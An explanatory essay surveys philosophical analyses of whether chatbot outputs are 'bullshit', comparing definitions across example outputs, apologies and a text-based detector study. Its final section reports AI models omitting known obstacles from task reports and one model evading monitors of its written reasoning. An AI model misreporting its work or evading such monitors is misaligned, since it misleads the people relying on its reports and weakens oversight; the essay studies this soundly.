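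This reply does not supply a bullshitter. Fisher accepts that people may sensibly talk about what a chatbot "says", if they mean what its sentences conventionally mean. But Hicks and colleagues are interested in bullshitting, which is an activity, so they need a speaker as well as a sentence. Easwaran discusses an example of John Searle's that shows the difference. An American soldier captured by Italian troops in the Second World War recites a half-remembered line of German poetry, hoping they will take him for a German officer. The line keeps its ordinary German meaning, but on Easwaran's account it is bullshit because of what the soldier is trying to do with it.

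Fisher herself replies that chatbot outputs play the role of contributions to a conversation. "The capital of France is Paris" appears in response to a question and conveys what the user asked for. Unlike the arrangement of the stones, the answer is not accidental, because developers built the system to respond to prompts. She can therefore define mindless bullshitting by the content a system issues, without claiming that the system says anything.

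Her reply helps Wyatt's account most, because it explains how a text can be "offered" as a contribution without a speaker to offer it. It only partly helps Stokke and Fallis's. The text now counts as an answer to the question under discussion, but their definition also depends on what the speaker is concerned about, and a role in a conversation doesn't supply that concern. Her reply helps Frankfurt's account even less, because a text can serve as an answer without any intention that it pass for an honest attempt at one.

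The reply also covers some simple devices. A Magic 8 Ball is a toy that displays answers such as "It is decidedly so" when someone asks a question and shakes it. Its makers designed it to respond to questions, so if someone seriously asks it whether a mushroom is safe to eat, the toy seems to meet Fisher's definition. That may be the right verdict, but most people who consult the toy are only pretending to ask it anything.

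### Chatbots as fictional characters

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless on the leading theories of meaning, because no communicative intention lies behind them and the systems do not follow linguistic conventions. But Mallory thinks the outputs are meaningful within a game of make-believe, in which the user treats the text as the words of a character called Siri or ChatGPT.

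In the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, real objects serve as props that guide what people imagine, and nobody need have made them for that purpose. If cracks in a rock happened to spell out "Once upon a time there were three bears", people could still enjoy the story. Games of make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot can find it on a map without believing that Italy is a boot. Similarly, people "ask" a pocket calculator for a sum and trust the "answer". How much they can learn depends on how reliably the prop tracks the facts, so people can learn things from Siri that they can't learn from a Ouija board.

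If users were not pretending, they would have to be deluded, and Joseph Weizenbaum thought some of them were. In the 1960s he built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Mallory finds it more plausible that she was playing along and wanted privacy while she typed about personal matters. If she had believed the therapist was real, she would have thought she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching the computer off at night. Mallory accepts that some people are mistaken, such as someone who argues with a Twitter bot, thinking it is a person.

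Under fictionalism, people can call a chatbot a bullshitter in much the way they call Sherlock Holmes a detective. Even Frankfurt's analysis can apply within the fiction, since a character can have attitudes, but it is hard to decide which attitudes this character has. ChatGPT has described itself as something that strives "to provide accurate and helpful information". The story about John Major and the pond is an honest mistake if users imagine a character like that, but bullshit if they imagine a bluffer. Users could choose the character that best predicts the system's errors, as Hicks and colleagues recommend, but then the fiction is only a convenient way to express how unreliable the system is.

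The fiction also doesn't identify anyone real whom users can hold responsible if they lose money because of a chatbot's answer. Anthony Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, holds that AI agents are accountable for their decisions only according to the fiction, and that developers should make clear to users that the agent is a fictional individual.

### The user, the authors of the training text and the developer

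Hicks and colleagues suggest that the bullshitter may be the person using the program. A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT does not care whether it is true, but wants the teacher to think that an attentive person wrote it. The student does need the essay to be on topic, because the plan would fail if the program responded to a request for an essay on the philosophy of science with a recipe for Bakewell tarts. This student fits Frankfurt's account well and even meets the concealment condition. But the user who asked for five articles on theories of truth (A) wanted real articles and was not trying to impress anybody. If only users can be bullshitters, then nobody was bullshitting when the program produced that list.

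Other users pass on machine text in good faith. Someone might read the story about Major and the pond, believe it and repeat it at dinner. Cohen raised the human version of this case against Frankfurt. As Kotzee explains the objection, if bullshit requires dishonesty, a statement should stop being bullshit as soon as an honest person repeats it. Frankfurt replied that it remains bullshit "insofar as it was originated by someone who was unconcerned" with its truth.

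That works if a chatbot reproduces an advertising slogan from its training text, because the slogan had a human originator. But as far as anyone knows, nobody had told the pond story before ChatGPT did. Either ChatGPT counts as "someone", which is the point in dispute, or the story has no originator and the dinner guest is not repeating bullshit. The second conclusion is strange, because the guest would be repeating bullshit if a bored journalist had made up the same story. Frankfurt could avoid it by allowing the originator to be a process that takes no account of truth, but he would then be giving up the requirement of an attitude. Kotzee says that people who are earnest but poorly informed are not bullshitting but "merely talking shit". That describes the guest fairly, but it doesn't settle what to call the story.

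The people who wrote the training text are not the speakers of the model's output, even though the model learned its words from them, because a word and a claim can have different histories. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* traces "racket", the sporting equipment, back through French to Arabic, but medieval speakers of Arabic are not the source of what a tennis commentator says today. Similarly, many people have written about prime ministers, garden parties and ponds without claiming that Major fell into a pond. These writers are more plausibly the source of the output's style. If the furniture company's mission statement (C) sounds like bullshit, that is partly because so many human mission statements do. But influencing how a text sounds does not make someone its speaker, just as a novelist is not the speaker of every imitation of their work.

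Developers are closer to the output, because they decide what the system is for. Hicks and colleagues think that even if ChatGPT has no intentions, somebody "somewhere along the line" is trying to deceive readers about the nature of the enterprise. How designers could speak through a program is easy to explain for older systems. The people who set up a bank's form letters decide which sentences the bank can send and which customer data each sentence reports. By contrast, nobody at OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should describe Major's fall, and engineers find the behaviour of such models hard to analyse and control.

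A developer can still be indifferent to truth in a more general way, by rewarding pleasing answers and advertising the result as knowledgeable. But then the developer's bullshit is in the advertising. If a phone maker has told its chatbot to avoid unflattering comparisons, however, it is reasonable to treat the evasive reply about batteries (D) as the company's own.

Because none of these people fits every case, Hicks and colleagues also call ChatGPT a "bullshit machine". A dictionary is not a bullshit artist just because a student uses it to find impressive words. ChatGPT does more than a dictionary or a pen, but it does not bluff on its own initiative as a person can, so they suggest that it might count as an originator of bullshit.

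The label makes sense if a machine can produce bullshit without any bullshitter, just as a bread machine makes bread without a baker. But Hicks and colleagues' own definition of bullshit mentions a speaker, so the machine can produce it only if somebody is the speaker. Cohen and Cova can use the label more easily because they define the product without mentioning a speaker.

### When a chatbot apologises

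Chatbots produce apologies as well as statements. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) considers how they respond when something goes wrong. One user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that", asked what the topic had been and offered to help "make things right". Another user asked Google's Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon in a story was a man. Gemini apologised for perpetuating a stereotype and blamed "a subconscious bias on my part".

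Magnus and colleagues measure these replies against what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a *categorical apology*. Its twelve features include accepting responsibility, feeling regret and promising not to repeat the wrong. At the other extreme is a rote apology, such as a bank's recorded message apologising for a delay. Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot can offer only rote apologies, however well its words fit the occasion. It has no remorse to express, and it may keep no record of the conversation to learn from. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even if they have made no mistake.

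Mallory's make-believe is less helpful here. Users who pretend that a chatbot has asserted that Paris is the capital of France can learn something about France, but if they pretend that it is sorry, they usually learn nothing about the world outside the pretence. Magnus and colleagues allow that a chatbot's apologies would carry information if it apologised more profusely for graver errors and refused to apologise when it had made none. The pretence can also have drawbacks. Friend and Goffin report in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* that critics of chatbots that imitate empathy fear that people who respond to them as real persons may become emotionally dependent on them.

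An apology can be sincere or insincere, but it is not true or false as a statement is, so Magnus and colleagues conclude that Frankfurt's charge of indifference to truth does not apply to it. The charge does apply to some of the statements that come with an apology. Gemini's remark about its subconscious bias was a factual claim in reply to a question, so Fisher's definition covers it too if nothing had assessed it. Briciu's definition is slightly broader because it includes what a speaker implies. Before the topic had been identified, Copilot's reply accepted that its earlier information was wrong. A person who did that might be careless about the evidence for the admission, but this would have little bearing on whether their regret was real.

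Easwaran's approach extends furthest, because he designed it to cover speech acts other than statements. He holds that an honest statement requires a characteristic intention and a matching belief, and that a speaker who lacks either one without believing the opposite is bullshitting. Magnus and colleagues suggest that bullshitting in an apology could be indifference to the moral record, meaning what happened and why it was wrong. A person who apologises to everyone just to smooth things over would then be bullshitting, but a chatbot would be only if a system without attitudes can be indifferent and if the chatbot is the one apologising.

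An output-based analysis could avoid those conditions, but Cohen's does not help here because, as Magnus and colleagues point out, the sentences are clear and a person could use the same ones to apologise sincerely. Cova's analysis could be applied by comparing how much an apology appears to repair with how much it does repair, but that depends on who is apologising as well as on the words. Somebody at the bank presumably decided to apologise for delays, so even the recorded message has a speaker. Copilot's reply was much more personal, but probably nobody at Microsoft knew about the $130.

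## How the analyses classify the same machine outputs

People ask chatbots for outputs like the five test cases more often than for apologies. The cases are a reading list (A), the capital of Spain (B), a mission statement (C), a comparison of two phone batteries (D) and the year a bridge opened (E). In the table, "Yes" means that the output is bullshit or, for analyses that define only the activity, that producing it is bullshitting. "Facts" means the verdict depends on facts the example leaves open, usually about how the system produced its answer. "Reading" means the verdict depends on a disputed interpretation.

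| Analysis | A: invented articles | B: Madrid | C: mission statement | D: battery reply | E: wrong bridge year | Needs attitudes? | Needs a speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, read as mere absence of concern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stokke and Fallis | Yes | Facts | Reading | Facts | No | Reading | Yes |
| Briciu | Yes | Facts | Reading | Reading | No | No | Yes |
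| Fisher | Yes | Facts | No | Facts | No | No | No |
| Cohen | No | No | Reading | No | No | No | No |
| Cova | Yes | No | Reading | Yes | Facts | No | No |
| Wyatt | Yes | No | Reading | Yes | Yes | No | Reading |

These verdicts depend on counting the system as a speaker wherever an analysis requires one. Stokke and Fallis's row also depends on counting a system as "concerned" to give a supported answer if it bases the answer on its evidence. Someone who thinks that only a mind can be concerned, and that the system has no mind, would fill in nearly the same row for Stokke and Fallis as for Frankfurt.

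### Output by output

Only Cohen's central account does not classify the list of invented articles (A) as bullshit, because the list is clear. The other analyses do, but for different reasons, and they would disagree if the example changed slightly. Suppose a prankster had filled a respected library catalogue with fake entries, and the chatbot had searched it carefully and copied out five of them. Fisher and Briciu would no longer call the list bullshit, because the system checked its answer against a source there was reason to trust. Wyatt still would, because the user would still have no articles to read.

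The mission statement (C) is the hardest to classify. It passes Cohen's negation test in a way, since people would be surprised by a furniture company that did *not* create lasting value, but their surprise doesn't show that they understand the sentence. "Our tables last for decades" and "We give money to local charities" are both clear, but neither is recognisable as what the company said. A critic who accepts looser paraphrases, such as "We make good furniture and people benefit from it", will judge the statement more leniently.

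For Cova and Wyatt, whether C is bullshit depends on whose inquiry matters. The company got the serviceable mission statement it wanted, but a customer who reads it to find out what the company is like learns almost nothing. Fisher's definition excludes the original request because the request was for a piece of writing, not for facts. If the customer later asks the company's chatbot what the company does, and it answers with the mission statement, the same words could be mindless bullshitting.

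Carson has no row because he offers counterexamples but no definition. Still, anyone who agrees that his politician is bullshitting will probably want to say the same of a chatbot that talks around the battery figures (D). Cova and Wyatt also count this as bullshit, because the customer still doesn't know which phone lasts longer. For Stokke and Fallis, the verdict depends on whether the chatbot lacks the figures or is vague only when the new phone has the worse battery.

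Fisher's definition handles evasion poorly. A system that checked every sentence about screen brightness and signal strength against an engineering handbook would not be mindlessly bullshitting, however useless its reply. Briciu can say a little more if the reply implies that no general comparison is possible, because a system that could have looked up the figures may have been careless about that implication. On the absence reading of Frankfurt, D is bullshit, but so is "The new battery lasts two hours longer", so that reading doesn't explain why the customer would object to the first answer and welcome the second.

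Fisher's, Briciu's, and Stokke and Fallis's analyses give a different result from Wyatt's for the bridge example (E). The system did what a careful person would have done, so its answer is not bullshit under the process-based analyses, except on the absence reading. The answer is bullshit under Wyatt's definition if the user wants the exact year, while under Cova's it depends on how easily someone could find the right year. On the absence reading, the answer would have been bullshit even if the website had been right.

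The remaining output, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" (B), is true, clear and responsive, so nothing is wrong with it under the output-based analyses. For Fisher, it is still mindless bullshitting if nothing assessed the sentence, which raises the question of whether training counts as assessment. For Briciu, a vast body of text that agrees about Madrid might be adequate evidence. On the absence reading, B and every other correct answer from a system that cares about nothing are bullshit, however the system arrived at them.

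### Should an analysis be selective?

Gunkel and Coghlan argued for an output-based analysis in 2025, partly in response to that result. As Wyatt presents it, they agree with Hicks and colleagues that language models sometimes produce bullshit, but they think flaws in the output make it bullshit, not indifference to truth. Even a model that seems to track the truth can produce answers with flaws such as "falsity, exaggeration, illogicality, damning shallowness, and pseudo-profundity". Critics can find these flaws without comparing the model to a person who might have cared about truth. The analysis also counts only some outputs as bullshit, because others don't have these flaws.

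The list of flaws needs more work before it can be used to classify outputs A to E. If falsity alone makes an output bullshit, the bridge date is bullshit even though it was carefully researched. The battery reply has none of the listed flaws, except perhaps shallowness, yet it is one of the more natural things to call bullshit. Wyatt notes that Gunkel and Coghlan don't develop a detailed account, so he offers his own definition.

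Wyatt illustrates selectivity with the invented reading list and the useful referee's report. He thinks it natural to answer the list with "Enough with the bullshit" and to tell ChatGPT to consult a reliable source such as PhilPapers. He also asks Claude to assess his draft as a hard-headed referee for the philosophy journal *Mind* would, and the report helps him improve the paper. People wouldn't usually call this report bullshit, but the analysis by Hicks and colleagues implies that it is.

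This is a good objection to the absence reading, but it doesn't favour output-based accounts over process-based ones. Fisher's, Briciu's, and Stokke and Fallis's analyses are selective too, and Wyatt allows that a more sophisticated process-based account might meet the objection. His two examples also differ in process as well as quality. Claude had the draft in its prompt, so the paper's text could constrain the report, whereas ChatGPT apparently had no source for its list. The examples therefore cannot show which difference explains people's reactions.

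A better test would compare two outputs of the same process. Suppose ChatGPT produces two reading lists without looking anything up, and by luck all five articles on the second list exist. On Wyatt's analysis only the first list is bullshit, while on Fisher's the program was mindlessly bullshitting both times. These verdicts are compatible because Wyatt's is about the lists and Fisher's is about how the program produced them. A user who learned how both lists were produced might well say that the second list was fine but that the chatbot had been bullshitting.

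Selectivity isn't always a merit, either. The New Age Bullshit Generator only assembles buzzwords, so an analysis that classified all its sentences as bullshit would be no worse for doing so. An analysis can also be selective in the wrong places, as Cohen's arguably is when it doesn't count the invented articles as bullshit. So it is reasonable to require selectivity only if a system's outputs differ in whatever makes something bullshit, and the two sides disagree about what that is.

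A defender of Frankfurt can therefore insist that a correct answer from an indifferent source is still bullshit. The article in The Bachelor takes this view. It rejects the objection that even if the models don't care about truth, their developers do, since unreliable models would not support such a valuable industry. Frankfurt's comparison with counterfeits helps the defender, because a forged banknote is still a forgery even if it is an exact copy.

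But if a chatbot is right about nearly every capital city and wrong about most obscure articles, users need to know which answers to check, and calling all of them bullshit doesn't help. Routledge objects to such blanket judgements and wants memorable concepts for specific kinds of problematic output or use. He also argues that neither Fisher nor Gunkel and Coghlan fully answer Hicks and colleagues on their own terms. That seems fair insofar as showing that an answer is useful cannot refute someone who defines bullshit by its source.

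The comparison with forgery has a weakness, though, because a forger wants the note to pass as real. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt denies that the bullshitter's speech is "anarchically impulsive" and says it is guided by a motive "unconcerned with how the things about which he speaks truly are". The absence reading leaves out this motive, which makes a chatbot's correct answer less like a forged banknote than like a photocopy that nobody has tried to spend.

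### Inferring the process from the text

People often call a text bullshit without knowing how it was produced. This seems to favour output-based analyses, but it also fits a definition based on the speaker's state of mind if, as Easwaran suggests, readers are inferring how the text was produced. Such an inference can be reasonable but wrong. Suppose an academic earnestly tries to explain something in technical terms, but even the intended audience cannot interpret the explanation. For Easwaran, the academic is not bullshitting, though the audience may reasonably conclude that they are.

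In another of his examples, a speaker criticises a public health report for its "Diffie-Hellman analysis" of case numbers. Diffie-Hellman is a method for agreeing on cryptographic keys. A listener who knows this can be fairly sure the speaker is using jargon to impress, because people who understand a subject seldom talk about it like that.

Style is a worse guide to how a text was produced when a machine wrote it. Inventing five articles, with plausible authors and journals, may take a person more work than looking up five real ones, so a list that detailed from a person is usually a sign that somebody consulted a source. A language model can generate an invented title as easily as a real one. It may also look everything up and then present the results in the padded style that its training rewarded.

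The strength of a stylistic clue depends on how much more common it is in unchecked answers than in checked ones. Suppose 60% of people's unchecked answers are vague, compared with 15% of their checked answers. Vagueness then quadruples the odds that an answer is unchecked. If the figures for a chatbot are 50% and 40%, vagueness multiplies the odds by only 1.25.

Content can be more informative than style. If none of the five articles exists, the system almost certainly didn't check them against a decent catalogue. But a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the bridge date was researched or made up, because the sentence could be the same in both cases. The reader would need to see the system's search record or follow a link to its source.

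Readers infer something about a human author's beliefs and intentions, but with a chatbot they may have good reason to conclude only that nothing checked the answer. That is enough for Fisher's definition, but it doesn't show that the chatbot aimed to impress anybody, as Easwaran's definition requires.

### A detector trained on imitation science

Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, tried to detect bullshit from text alone. They think chatbots usually produce it, partly because the training text contains so much human bullshit and partly because of how companies turn language models into products. They don't think chatbots necessarily produce it, because developers can connect them to calculators and trusted sources. "Language game" is Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for a way of using words that belongs to a particular activity,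 such as giving orders or telling jokes.

They built the detector as follows:

1. They collected 1,000 articles from the scientific journal *Nature* as examples of precise, factual writing.
2. They gave ChatGPT the same 1,000 titles, along with the journal's instructions to authors, and asked it to write the articles. The results included made-up data and long vague passages.
3. They trained one program to tell the two sets apart by word frequencies and another to do so by the contexts in which words appeared.
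4. They combined the two programs' confidence scores into a scale from 0 to 100, on which higher scores mean that a text is more like ChatGPT's articles and less like *Nature*'s.

Both programs told the two sets apart with 100% accuracy. Their scores for the texts in the later experiments were only weakly correlated (0.28), which suggests that the programs relied on different features.

Trevisan and colleagues then applied the detector to texts that, as far as they knew, neither scientists nor ChatGPT had written. They compared 45 British party manifestos from 1945 to 2005 with 45 transcripts of everyday speech. They chose this comparison because George Orwell had contrasted political language with ordinary talk. The manifestos scored 49.36 on average and the transcripts 9.40.

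The other experiment used the anthropologist David Graeber's idea of a "bullshit job", one so pointless or harmful that even the person doing it cannot justify it. Trevisan and colleagues chose ten texts associated with each of Graeber's five classes of bullshit job and ten contrasting texts for each class, 100 texts in all.

| Graeber's class | Texts associated with bullshit jobs | Average | Contrast texts | Average |
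|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flunkies | Biographies of chief executives | 54.96 | Biographies of engineers | 13.28 |
| Goons | Corporate mission statements | 62.43 | Texts by whistleblowers, health educators and human rights services | 40.22 |
| Duct tapers | Complaints policies and business apologies | 42.50 | Practical instructions for repairs and making things | 31.08 |
| Box tickers | Texts by or about compliance officers | 24.38 | Texts by farmers, chefs, nurses and others | 20.71 |
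| Taskmasters | Statements by leadership professionals | 47.16 | Job descriptions for manual and practical work | 25.14 |

The bullshit-job texts scored higher in every class, though the difference for duct tapers was not statistically significant. Trevisan and colleagues give overall averages of 52.47 for the bullshit-job texts and 28.87 for the contrast texts. But with ten texts in each group, the class averages work out to overall figures of about 46.3 and 26.1, so some of the published numbers must be wrong.

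A larger problem is that the scores may measure ChatGPT's style rather than ignorance. The training articles differed both in whether their authors had done the research and in whether ChatGPT had written them. An early version of the word-frequency program recognised *Nature* articles by words such as "figure", which the researchers then removed, but other such differences may remain. To separate ignorance from style, researchers could give ChatGPT the real data and have it write accurate articles. If those scored as high as the invented ones, the detector would be measuring style. The manifesto comparison has a similar problem because it compares written text with speech.

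Trevisan and colleagues acknowledge that they can say only that the detector finds some language game, not necessarily which one. They still regard the results for manifestos and bullshit jobs as compelling evidence that it measures bullshit. A more cautious conclusion is that it measures a style common to ChatGPT's imitation scientific writing, manifestos and corporate prose.

So although they chose the training examples with Frankfurt's definition in mind, the detector in effect applies an output-based analysis. It comes closest to half of Cova's definition. Manifestos, executives' biographies and mission statements are all meant to make a good impression, and the detector may recognise how such writing sounds. It does not test for the other half, whether the text contributes less than it seems to. It would probably give the furniture company's mission statement (C) a high score, but correcting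 the year in the bridge answer (E) should hardly affect that answer's score.

A later benchmark of repetitive AI writing, *SlopBench* (2026), makes weaker claims about surface features. It compares how often markers such as "delve", "tapestry" and stock apologies occur across many outputs, but treats no single marker as enough to make a text "slop", a slang term for poor machine writing. But the typical score for a marker was nearly always at one end of the scale or the other, so the count rarely captured differences of degree.

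### When the fault is something left out

Current systems also report on the long tasks they carry out, and these reports can mislead by omission. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises the finding as an increased tendency to omit *known* obstacles, so the models had noticed at least some of the obstacles they left out.

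Suppose a system has to add up a company's sales from twelve monthly spreadsheets but cannot open the one for June. It reports, "I added up the monthly figures and put the total in the summary sheet." The sentence is true of the eleven months it could read, but a manager will assume the total covers the whole year.

The fault falls outside Cohen's analysis, because the report is clear and an omission leaves no sentence to paraphrase. Fisher's definition concerns the content a system issues. If the system checked the sum and the location of the total, it has assessed what it explicitly reported. On the absence reading of Frankfurt, the report is bullshit, but it would have been bullshit even if it had mentioned June.

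Briciu's definition is more useful because it covers what a speaker implies. The report implies that the total is complete, and the system had clear evidence that it wasn't. Stokke and Fallis's analysis can also classify the case if the question under discussion is whether the whole job is done and the report counts as an answer to it. On Cova's account, the report appears to give a year's total but gives less, and it is bullshit if a minimally competent colleague could easily discover the gap, perhaps by opening the folder.

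Wyatt's definition gives a less certain result. The report is misleading, but an eleven-month total might still further one of the manager's aims, such as estimating the year's sales. The omission could then be serious without making the report bullshit.

"Deception" may also be a better word for the omission, as the heading "Blocker Deception" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) suggests. Kenyon and Saul distinguish bullshitting from choosing one's words to keep an audience from learning something. If the system left out June so that the manager would think the job was finished, their distinction would count against calling the omission bullshit. If the system merely produced the kind of report that usually follows a successful task, "bullshit" fits better.

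According to OpenAI, extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced the omissions. This fits either explanation, because an instruction can correct a bad habit or discourage concealment. The model's written reasoning might help distinguish them, but Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of that reasoning in some tests. Reasoning that shows no sign of concealment is therefore weak evidence that the model concealed nothing.
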